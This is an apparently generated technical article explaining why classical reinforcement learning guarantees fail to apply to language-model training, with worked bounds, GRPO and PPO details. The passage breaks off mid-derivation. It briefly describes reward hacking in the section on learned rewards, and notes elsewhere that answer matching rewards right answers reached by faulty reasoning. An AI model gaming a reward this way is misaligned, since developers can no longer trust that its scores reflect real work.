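# Why classical reinforcement learning theory does not transfer to language models

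## How reinforcement learning is used to train language models

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Over several decades, researchers have proved many theorems about it. The best known bound how many trials an agent needs before it acts almost optimally (its sample complexity), or how much reward it gives up while it learns (its regret).

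Since 2022, AI companies have used reinforcement learning at scale on large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting a very large amount of existing text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them so that the model's answers score better on some measure, such as whether it solves a maths problem correctly.

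Nobody can use the theorems of classical reinforcement learning to work out what a particular training run will do to a language model, because the theorems assume conditions that the training doesn't fully meet. They assume a set of situations small enough to visit repeatedly, an agent that deliberately tries what it has not tried, and a reward that stays fixed. Language-model training meets some of these conditions poorly and others not at all, and how poorly depends on how the training works.

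### States, actions and rewards on a grid

Most of the theory describes a problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. For example, a robot on a four-by-four grid might start in one corner and have to reach a charging point in the opposite corner. The sixteen squares are the states, and the four directions are the actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing on each square after each action. The robot might move in the chosen direction nine times in ten and slip sideways otherwise. The reward is 1 for reaching the charging point and 0 for every other move. The process is "Markov" because the next square depends only on the present square and the chosen direction, not on the robot's earlier route.

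A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. On this grid it fits in a table of 64 numbers. One attempt is an episode, and the number of actions in it is the *horizon*, here at most twenty. The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards that come later:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

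With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that arrives in the minimum six moves has a return of $0.9^5$, about 0.59, and one that takes ten moves has a return of about 0.39. With $\gamma = 1$, both returns are 1. The robot has to find the policy with the highest expected return without knowing the slip probabilities in advance.

### The same terms applied to text

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how the parts of an MDP correspond to writing a response.

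| Term | Robot on the grid | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | one of 16 squares | the prompt plus all tokens written so far |
| Action | one of 4 directions | the next token |
| Transition | usually as steered, sometimes a slip | the new token joins the end of the text |
| Reward | 1 at the charging point | usually 0 until the response ends, then one score |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | usually 1 |
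| Policy | a table of 64 probabilities | the language model itself |
| Episode | one attempt | one response |
| Horizon | up to 20 moves | the number of tokens in the response |

If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the response, the state at step $t$ is $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ and the action is $y_t$. The current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The Markov condition also holds, but only trivially, because the state contains the whole history.

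The Qwen3 models, which appear again below, have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*), so they have 151,669 possible actions in every state, compared with the robot's four.

Many implementations treat the entire response as a single action instead of treating each token as one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The horizon is then 1, and the action set is every text the model could write. When the only reward comes at the end, both descriptions lead to the same policy gradient, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. But a theoretical bound that depends on the horizon or the number of actions can differ greatly between the two descriptions.

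### Where the reward comes from

The states, actions and transitions follow from how language models write. The reward is something the developer has to choose.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed check. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known one; for code, it runs a test suite. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gave a response 1 if its answer matched and −1 if it did not. Because answer-checking programs make mistakes with roots and fractions, DAPO used a language model to rewrite the problems to have whole-number answers. For example, a question whose answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ became one asking for $a+b+c$. Answer matching checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets the full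 reward.

A *learned reward* comes from another model. Typically, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Its score then stands in for their judgement. This allows training on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving helpful advice. It also allows reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that the reward model rates highly for the wrong reasons. *DAPO* gives this as the reason for checking answers by rule instead. Some developers skip the separate reward model and ask an existing language model to grade the responses, which also counts as a learned reward here.

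A reward model can depend on correctness checks. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek scored maths answers with a reward model whose training data it built from checks of whether answers were correct.

Whatever its source, the score usually covers the whole response and is called an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* also scores the intermediate steps, and DeepSeek tried both kinds.

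### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle. The system draws a batch of prompts, samples several responses to each from the current model, scores them, and changes the model's weights to make the better-than-average responses more probable. It then discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated model.

The rule for changing the weights goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who called it REINFORCE. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $R(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$. The weights enter only through the probabilities, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The gradient is therefore itself an average over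 responses that the model samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big( (R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more probable. The multiplier $R - b$ sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction. The update does not require differentiating the reward, so a pass or fail from a test suite is enough.

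The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it from the reward $R$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The expected gradient stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on the response being scored, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the weights are. The difference $R - b$ estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better than average the response was. Williams already covered the case of a single reward at the end of an episode, which applies to a language model whose answer is scored once. He also assumed that the sources of prompts and rewards do not change over time.

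Methods differ mostly in how they estimate the baseline. One common approach trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward from each state. DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method in *DeepSeekMath*, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, which compares each response with the others to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

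$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 responses out of 16 are right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage rises to 3.87. If all sixteen are right, or all sixteen wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

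With an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct solution begins with a page-long false start, training reinforces the false start along with the rest.

GRPO differs from REINFORCE with a baseline in two ways. First, the group mean includes the response's own reward, which violates the condition that the baseline be independent of the response. Lambert shows that this alone only rescales the advantages by a constant (15/16 for a group of sixteen). Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which matters more because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers leave out the division for that reason.

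#### Clipping

Sampling responses is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first of these, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, addressed this with a method known as PPO, and GRPO borrows its central device. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that sampled the batch, and let

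$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

be the ratio by which the probability of a token has changed since then. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of the range. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had probability 0.50. If its advantage is positive, the update pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.60, where the expression goes flat and the push stops. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.40. If an update has moved the token the wrong way, the minimum picks the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct the mistake.

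Clipping is crude, but it makes a large difference. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

Clipping the probability ratio limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 is clipped at 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, and later runs have used the same values.

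#### The KL penalty

Clipping restrains how far the policy moves within one batch, but over hundreds of batches the policy can still drift far from where it started. To discourage this, many developers subtract a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the objective. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, often of the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over tokens the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and DeepSeek used 0.04.

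Put together, the GRPO objective for one prompt is the average over the group, and over the tokens of each response, of the clipped term minus the penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \Big( \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} \Big)$$

The penalty made sense with learned rewards because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. It has become less common with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* drops it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects switch it off.

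### A training run in numbers

Whether a theorem is informative about a training run depends on the run's size, so a specific example is useful. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with about 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems, then studied what had changed in mathematics and elsewhere. They used the following settings.

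| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Method | GRPO |
| Training problems | 48,000, in mathematics |
| Reward | whether the final answer is correct |
| Training steps | 200 |
| Prompts per step | 512 |
| Responses per prompt | 16 |
| Longest response allowed | 16,384 tokens |
| Sampling | temperature 1, no truncation |
| Prompts per gradient update | 128 |
| Clipping limits | 0.2 below, 0.28 above |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ |

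Temperature 1 without truncation means the responses are sampled directly from the model's own probabilities, with no adjustment to make them more or less varied. Each step produces 8,192 responses, and the whole run produces about 1.64 million. The run draws 102,400 prompts from a pool of 48,000, so a typical problem comes up about twice and gets about 34 attempts in total. Each step splits its prompts across four gradient updates, for a total of 800 over the run. Clipping has no effect on the first of the four, because the policy has not yet changed and every ratio is 1.

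If every response ran to the length limit, the model would write about 27 billion tokens during reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team pretrained it on 36 trillion, more than a thousand times as many.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled the problems for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* from two existing collections, taking easier problems from one and harder ones from the other. They report 47,000 problems in total. They had already trained the same base model on these problems for 140 steps, with very similar settings and no KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues list no KL coefficient for their run, so it probably had no penalty either. Cheng and colleagues also trained two companion models. One used the same base model and added 5,000 coding problems, for which the reward was the fraction of ten tests that the code passed. The other started from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT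 and used only the mathematics problems.

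## What the classical theorems guarantee

The classical theorems put an upper bound on how much experience an agent, such as the robot on the grid, needs to find a good policy. The bound holds for every MDP of a given size, including the hardest. But researchers measure the experience needed in three ways, and an algorithm can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the horizon and $K$ the number of episodes. $V^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start of an episode, and $V^*$ is that of the best policy. If an algorithm follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its expected return falls short of the best policy's by $\Delta_k = V^* - V^{\pi_k}$.

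### Three ways to count the cost of learning

Sometimes only the final policy matters. The algorithm experiments for $\tau$ episodes, stops, and returns one policy $\hat\pi$. It is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if in every MDP

$$\Pr\big(V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall the user tolerates and $\delta$ is the chance of failure the user accepts. The sample complexity is $\tau$. Rewards lost during the experiments do not count. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call this task best-policy identification.

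A robot that has to work while it learns has no separate testing phase. The *PAC-MDP* criterion therefore counts bad episodes:

$$N_\varepsilon = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_k > \varepsilon\}$$

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this count stays below some polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, however long the agent acts. Sham Kakade introduced the idea in 2003, and Strehl, Li and Littman gave the definition its usual form in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009). They counted time steps in a process that never restarts, and used $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the horizon. The definition does not limit when the bad episodes occur or how bad they are.

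*Regret* adds up every shortfall, large or small:

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

A useful regret bound grows more slowly than $K$, so that the average shortfall tends to zero.

Suppose the best policy on the grid earns 1 per episode, and compare three robots.

- The surveyor spends 50,000 episodes mapping the grid and earns almost nothing, then returns a nearly perfect policy. As a PAC algorithm it does well, but by then its regret is close to 50,000.
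- The settler quickly finds a policy that falls short by 0.04 and stops learning. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it makes no further PAC-MDP mistakes, yet its regret grows by 40,000 every million episodes.
- The truant acts perfectly except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it stands still. A million episodes include 1,000 square numbers, so its regret is only 1,000. But it never stops failing completely, so no PAC-MDP bound holds for it.

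*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proved that part of this conflict is unavoidable. The argument needs only a *bandit*, an MDP with one state and a horizon of 1, whose actions are called arms. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. A PAC-MDP algorithm with a tolerance below 0.1 must, with high probability, stop pulling the worse arm after finitely many pulls. If that arm's probability is instead 0.7, the results that made the algorithm stop pulling it are less likely but still possible. When they occur, the algorithm stops pulling what is now the better arm and loses an average of 0.1 per pull forever. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $K$.

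A PAC-MDP bound converts into a regret bound for a chosen number of episodes $K$. If at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are bad, regret is at most $CH/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon K$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $K^{-1/3}$ minimizes this bound and gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$, while the best algorithms achieve order $\sqrt{K}$. Over a million episodes, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger criterion, *Uniform-PAC*, which bounds $N_\varepsilon$ for all values of $\varepsilon$ at once, and built an algorithm that satisfies it. With high probability, such an algorithm converges to an optimal policy and has regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. The bandit argument concerns expected regret, which includes the unlucky runs, so it does not rule this out.

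### Why optimism works

Exploring by random moves can take exponentially long. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with RiverSwim, a row of $S$ states with a reward only at the far right. The agent starts at the far left, and each episode is just long enough to get across. A move to the right succeeds with probability $1 - 1/S$; otherwise the agent drifts left. Until the agent finds the reward, its estimates don't favor either direction, so it picks at random. It needs on the order of $2^S$ episodes to get across once. That is about 1.4 million for 20 states and more than a quadrillion for 50.

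Most algorithms with polynomial guarantees rely on optimism instead. The proof is easiest to see for a bandit with $K$ pulls. The algorithm counts how often it has pulled each arm, $n(a)$, and records the average reward so far, $\hat\mu(a)$. It puts an interval of half-width

$$\beta(a) = \sqrt{2 \log K / n(a)}$$

around each average. With high probability, every true mean $\mu(a)$ lies inside its interval throughout the run. The algorithm always pulls the arm whose interval reaches highest. If $a^*$ is the best arm and $a$ is the arm it pulls, then

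$$\mu(a^*) \;\le\; \hat\mu(a^*) + \beta(a^*) \;\le\; \hat\mu(a) + \beta(a) \;\le\; \mu(a) + 2\beta(a)$$

The outer inequalities hold because the true means lie inside their intervals, and the middle one holds because of how the algorithm chooses arms. So pulling arm $a$ loses at most $2\beta(a)$ in expected reward compared with pulling the best arm, and each pull narrows that arm's interval. In a million pulls, the algorithm chooses an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best at most about 11,000 times, because after that the arm's interval is too narrow for the algorithm to choose it again.

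With many states, the algorithm counts visits $N(s,a)$ to each pair of state and action and estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P$ from those counts. To each pair it gives a bonus $b(s,a)$ of about $H\sqrt{L/N(s,a)}$, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The bonus contains $H$ because a wrong estimate of where a move leads can distort everything the agent expects to earn afterwards. The algorithm then plans backwards from the last step:

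$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \min\Big(H,\; r(s,a) + b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big)$$

After the last step no reward remains, so the estimate and the true optimal value are both zero. If the estimate is at least the true optimal value at step $h+1$, the same holds at step $h$, because the bonus makes up for the error in $\hat P$. By induction, the estimate never falls below the true optimal value at any step.

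The shortfall in an episode is therefore at most the optimistic estimate minus what the policy earns. Up to constants and smaller terms, that difference is the sum of the bonuses along the agent's route. If an episode goes badly, the agent must have passed through state-action pairs it had rarely tried, and those pairs now have smaller bonuses.

It remains to add up the bonuses. The $n$-th visit to a pair contributes about $H\sqrt{L/n}$, and $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{N}$ is at most $2\sqrt{N}$. The run makes $KH$ visits to $SA$ pairs, and the total is largest when the visits spread evenly. Up to constants and smaller terms,

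$$R(K) \lesssim H\sqrt{L} \cdot \sqrt{SA \cdot KH} = \sqrt{H^3 S A K L}$$

### From E3 to UCBVI

Researchers took about fifteen years to reach proofs this tight. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). The algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried the actions there often enough. If the known states allow a near-optimal return, it exploits them; otherwise, it heads for an unknown state. Kearns and Singh proved that the number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states, the number of available actions and the horizon.

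R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in the same year, needs no separate decision between exploring and exploiting. It pretends that every pair it has tried too few times leads to the highest possible reward, then follows the best plan for that imaginary MDP. Strehl and colleagues bound its number of bad time steps by about

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

leaving out logarithms. The factor $S^2A$ is the number of transition probabilities it has to estimate. With $\gamma = 0.95$, which corresponds to a horizon of about 20, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ alone is 64 million. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, later proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, with the horizon only cubed.

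R-MAX uses a sharp threshold to separate tried state-action pairs from untried ones. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, replaces the threshold with confidence intervals that shrink at every visit. It plans for the most favourable MDP that fits the data so far. For episodes of fixed length, its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3 S^2 A K}$. This is a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ worse than the bound derived above, because UCRL2 has to allow for errors in the distribution over all $S$ next states.

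*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) removed that factor with UCBVI, the algorithm whose backward planning appears above. Planning uses the transition probabilities only to compute the average value of the next state, and an interval around that one number can be much narrower than one around all the probabilities. The paper then removed another factor of $\sqrt{H}$ by basing the bonus on how much the next state's value varies. Over an episode, these variances add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most $H^2$, so the errors grow with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$. If the run is long enough, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$.

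Researchers still work on the theory of small MDPs. In the dissertation *Across the Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Model Spectrum*, Zhou (2026) proves regret bounds that shrink when the environment has little randomness. The dissertation covers reinforcement learning for language models in separate parts.

### How much experience every algorithm needs

Better algorithms cannot reduce the cost indefinitely. Domingues and colleagues considered any algorithm that is PAC in every finite MDP, and proved that in some MDP its expected number of episodes is at least

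$$\mathbb{E}(\tau) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{3456} \cdot \frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an episode's return can be as high as $H$, and $\varepsilon$ is measured on the same scale. The theorem requires $\varepsilon \le H/24$ and $\delta \le 1/16$, and it allows transition probabilities to differ between steps. An algorithm related to UCBVI achieves the same order, so only the constant and the logarithmic factors could still improve.

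Every factor comes from the MDP that Domingues and colleagues built for the proof. The agent begins in a waiting state, which it can leave at any of about $H/3$ moments. It then moves through a branching tree to one of at least $S/4$ end points and takes one of $A$ actions there. For all but one combination of moment, end point and action, it has an even chance of reaching a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives no reward. For the remaining combination, the chance of reaching the good state is slightly higher, $1/2 + p$.

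The agent is in effect looking for one slightly biased coin among about $HSA/12$, and it gets one toss per episode. The number of coins accounts for $S$, $A$ and one factor of $H$ in the bound. Telling a coin with bias $p$ from a fair one takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/p^2$ tosses. Since the good state gives reward for about $H/3$ steps, a difference of order $\varepsilon$ in the return corresponds to a bias of order $\varepsilon/H$. Testing a coin therefore takes on the order of $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, which accounts for the remaining factors in the bound.

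If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, there is no special moment to find, and $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. The remaining $H^2$ depends on the scale used to measure reward. When an episode earns one score between 0 and 1, as a language model's response does with an outcome reward, the construction with a special moment gives $HSA/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is measured on the same scale as the score.

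### A ten-by-ten grid

Enlarge the robot's grid to ten by ten, so that it has 100 states and 4 actions. The opposite corner is 18 moves away, and a horizon of 20 leaves a little slack. Let $\delta = 0.05$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which is 1% of the highest possible return. Then $H^3SA$ is 3.2 million, and the lower bound is

$$\frac{3{,}200{,}000}{3456} \cdot \frac{\log 20}{0.04} \approx 69{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

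or about 1.4 million moves. That applies to the worst MDP with these dimensions. A real grid is much easier, since each move can only lead to a neighbouring square. If moves never slipped, one try would reveal where each move leads. For MDPs without randomness, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, quote a bound for R-MAX of $SAH$ moves, which here is 8,000 moves or 400 episodes.

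The upper bounds for the general case are far less encouraging. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, tightened the constants in Azar and colleagues' theorems. For UCBVI with the simpler bonus, which ignores the variance, they bound regret by

$$10eHL\sqrt{SAHK} + \tfrac{8}{3}eH^2S^2AL^2, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5H^2SAK}{\delta}$$

Regret can never exceed $HK$, the regret of an agent that earns nothing while the best policy earns the maximum, so a bound above $HK$ is vacuous. On the ten-by-ten grid, the formula first gives a bound below $HK$ at about 25 billion episodes. The bound for the variance-based bonus grows more slowly in long runs, but it takes about 2.8 trillion episodes to drop below $HK$ because its second term has a much larger constant.

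| Result for $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=20$ | Episodes |
|---|---|
| R-MAX, if moves never slip: enough to find the best policy | 400 |
| Lower bound, worst MDP, within 1% of the highest return | 69,000 |
| UCBVI, simple bonus: regret bound stops being vacuous | 25 billion |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus: regret bound stops being vacuous | 2.8 trillion |

These rows measure different things, and the lower bound allows transitions to vary by step while the UCBVI bounds do not. Still, the range shows that the order of a bound is a poor guide to its value on a particular problem. Drago and colleagues also ran the algorithms on random MDPs with three states and three actions. With a horizon of 10 and a million episodes, both bounds are still vacuous at $\delta = 0.05$, because the simple one is about 8 times $HK$ and the variance-based one about 290 times. Yet the algorithm with the variance-based bonus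 learned much faster than the one with the simple bonus.

### What the proofs assume

Four premises do most of the work in these proofs.

| Premise | Where the optimism proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The states and actions are finite, and the agent can revisit them | An interval narrows only when the same pair comes up again, and the regret sum runs over all $SA$ pairs |
| The algorithm chooses its own exploration | The middle inequality holds because the algorithm takes the action with the highest optimistic value |
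| Rewards and transitions stay fixed | The averages pool old observations with new ones |
| Evaluation takes place in the environment used for learning | $V^\pi$ refers to the same MDP, with the same starting states, during learning and afterwards |

Azar and colleagues also assume that the algorithm knows the reward function, but this assumption matters less because the proof extends to unknown, noisy rewards as long as their averages stay the same.

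If the states are finite but far too numerous to revisit, the theorems remain true but guarantee nothing useful. This is the case for a language model, whose states are all the texts it could write. If any of the other three premises fails, the theorems no longer apply. For example, suppose the grid's floor gets wetter after 10,000 episodes and the robot slips more often. Its many earlier visits have left a narrow interval around an outdated number, so it has little reason to try the affected routes again. Similarly, if someone moves the robot to a new grid after training, zero regret on the old grid puts no limit on its losses on the new one.

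### Three tests of transfer

Whether a theorem of this kind carries over to language-model training depends on three questions.

A theorem's premise can fail by a measurable amount. If the rewards drift slowly, for instance, a theorem that includes the rate of drift can replace one that assumes no drift.

To check whether a bound is non-vacuous at real scale, we can put the numbers from an actual run into the formula, with its constants included, and compare the result with the trivial value. The mathematics run of Cheng and colleagues sampled about 1.64 million responses. A guarantee that begins at 25 billion episodes would not apply to that run, even if a language model had only 100 states.

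*Does a bound predict which runs succeed?* A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it is larger for harder problems. A bound can also pass the other two tests and fail this one, because a worst-case bound depends only on quantities such as $S$, $A$ and $H$, and two problems with the same values of these can differ enormously in difficulty. Strehl and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds can be too conservative for MDPs met in practice, but defended them as a guide to designing better exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several earlier bounds with real training runs and found that the bounds did not correlate well with success and failure.

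## State spaces too large to visit, with transitions already known

In the mathematics run of Cheng and colleagues, the model chose among about 150,000 tokens at each of up to 16,384 positions. The number of possible responses to a single prompt is therefore roughly

$$150{,}000^{16{,}384} \approx 10^{84{,}800}$$

The whole run sampled about 1.64 million responses. Almost all possible texts are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't make the bounds useful. If only one token in a hundred involves a real choice, always between two options, a full-length response contains about 164 choices, which allow about $10^{49}$ responses. The run's 1.64 million samples would be enough to try every combination of only 20 such choices.

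Each beginning of a response is a separate state-action pair, so the number of pairs, like the number of states, is about $10^{84,800}$. The R-MAX bound is proportional to that number, and UCBVI's regret bound is vacuous until there are more episodes than pairs. Any bound that is linear in the number of states is vacuous here.

The visit counts fail in the same way. A typical problem in the run got about 34 attempts, all starting from the same prompt. Once two attempts differ by one token, they never share a state again. Nearly every count $N(s,a)$ is therefore 0 or 1, and the confidence intervals used for optimistic exploration never narrow.

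### One rewarded response

R-MAX needed at most 400 episodes on the ten-by-ten grid without slips, even though 20 moves in 4 directions make about a trillion routes. That was enough because the routes keep meeting on the same 100 squares. But texts form a tree, so routes that split never meet again.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved worst-case bounds on the number of steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. One algorithm needs at most $H\lceil A^H/2 \rceil$ steps in every deterministic MDP, and for every algorithm there is a deterministic MDP in which it needs at least $H(\lceil A^H/2 \rceil - 1)$. An episode has $H$ steps, so both bounds come to about half of $A^H$ episodes.

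The upper bound comes from trying action sequences in random order and keeping the best one. Trying half of them gives at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal sequence.

The lower bound uses a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. One leaf has a reward of 1, and the reward is 0 everywhere else. There are $A^H$ such MDPs, one for each leaf. Until an algorithm finds the rewarded leaf, it receives only zero rewards, so it acts identically in all the MDPs that remain possible, and each failed episode rules out at most one of them. If it stops after trying well under half the leaves, the rewarded leaf is probably still untried, and the algorithm's final guess can be right for only one of the remaining MDPs.

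All these MDPs share the same states and transitions, so knowing the transitions in advance would not help the algorithm. A language model generates text in this same tree.

The theorem does not apply to actual training because many responses earn the reward and the model does not start by choosing tokens uniformly. If a share $q$ of the sampled responses is correct, the first correct one takes $1/q$ samples on average, regardless of vocabulary size or response length. The difficulty depends on how much probability the base model gives to correct responses, which is called its coverage.

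### An episode as a single choice

The tree also removes the need to estimate transitions, which takes up much of the classical proofs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the dynamics of text generation as "deterministic, known, and tree-structured". An analysis of text generation therefore does not need the factor $S^2A$ in the R-MAX bound or the factor $H$ in UCBVI's bonus, because both come from estimating transitions.

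When each response gets one score at the end, training on single responses becomes a *contextual bandit* problem. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, the context, before each pull, and the best arm can depend on it. Here the prompt is the context and the whole response is the arm. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) starts from this formulation for outcome rewards.

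The bandit has one step and no dynamics, but it has $A^H$ arms, one for each possible response. This number grows exponentially with $H$, as the number of states did, and if the arms had nothing in common, a learner would have to try each one separately. To avoid this, the learner must predict the score of an untried response from the scores of others, which a neural network can sometimes do but a table cannot.

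*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows how much the tree structure simplifies the problem in principle. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability that uniformly random tokens, written after taking action $a$ in state $s$, end in a correct answer. Wherever $Q$ is positive, at least one correct continuation exists. A policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q$ therefore never enters a branch without a correct answer if it can avoid one, so it solves every solvable problem. But the policy needs the values of $Q$, and estimating them by sampling random tokens can take on the order of $A^H$ samples.

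The reduction to a bandit also depends on the score coming only at the end. Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two options, and only one of the 1,024 combinations is right. With an outcome reward, a learner may have to try nearly all the combinations, but if a process reward marks each choice as right or wrong, the learner has to test at most 20 options. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly rewards logical milestones to reach behaviour that the base model rarely produces in full.

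### Is GRPO just supervised learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) call the language-model MDP degenerate in *RL in Name Only?*. They object to defining the state as only the list of past actions, and to GRPO spreading the final reward evenly over all the tokens. They argue that, with these choices, GRPO amounts to supervised learning on the model's own filtered output.

The derivation starts from the GRPO objective. Drop the KL penalty, and assume that no probability ratio reaches a clipping limit. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the advantage comes out of the sum over tokens. If the reward is 1 or 0, all correct responses to a prompt share one advantage $A^+$ and all wrong ones share another, $A^-$. When the responses come from the current model, the gradient for that prompt is

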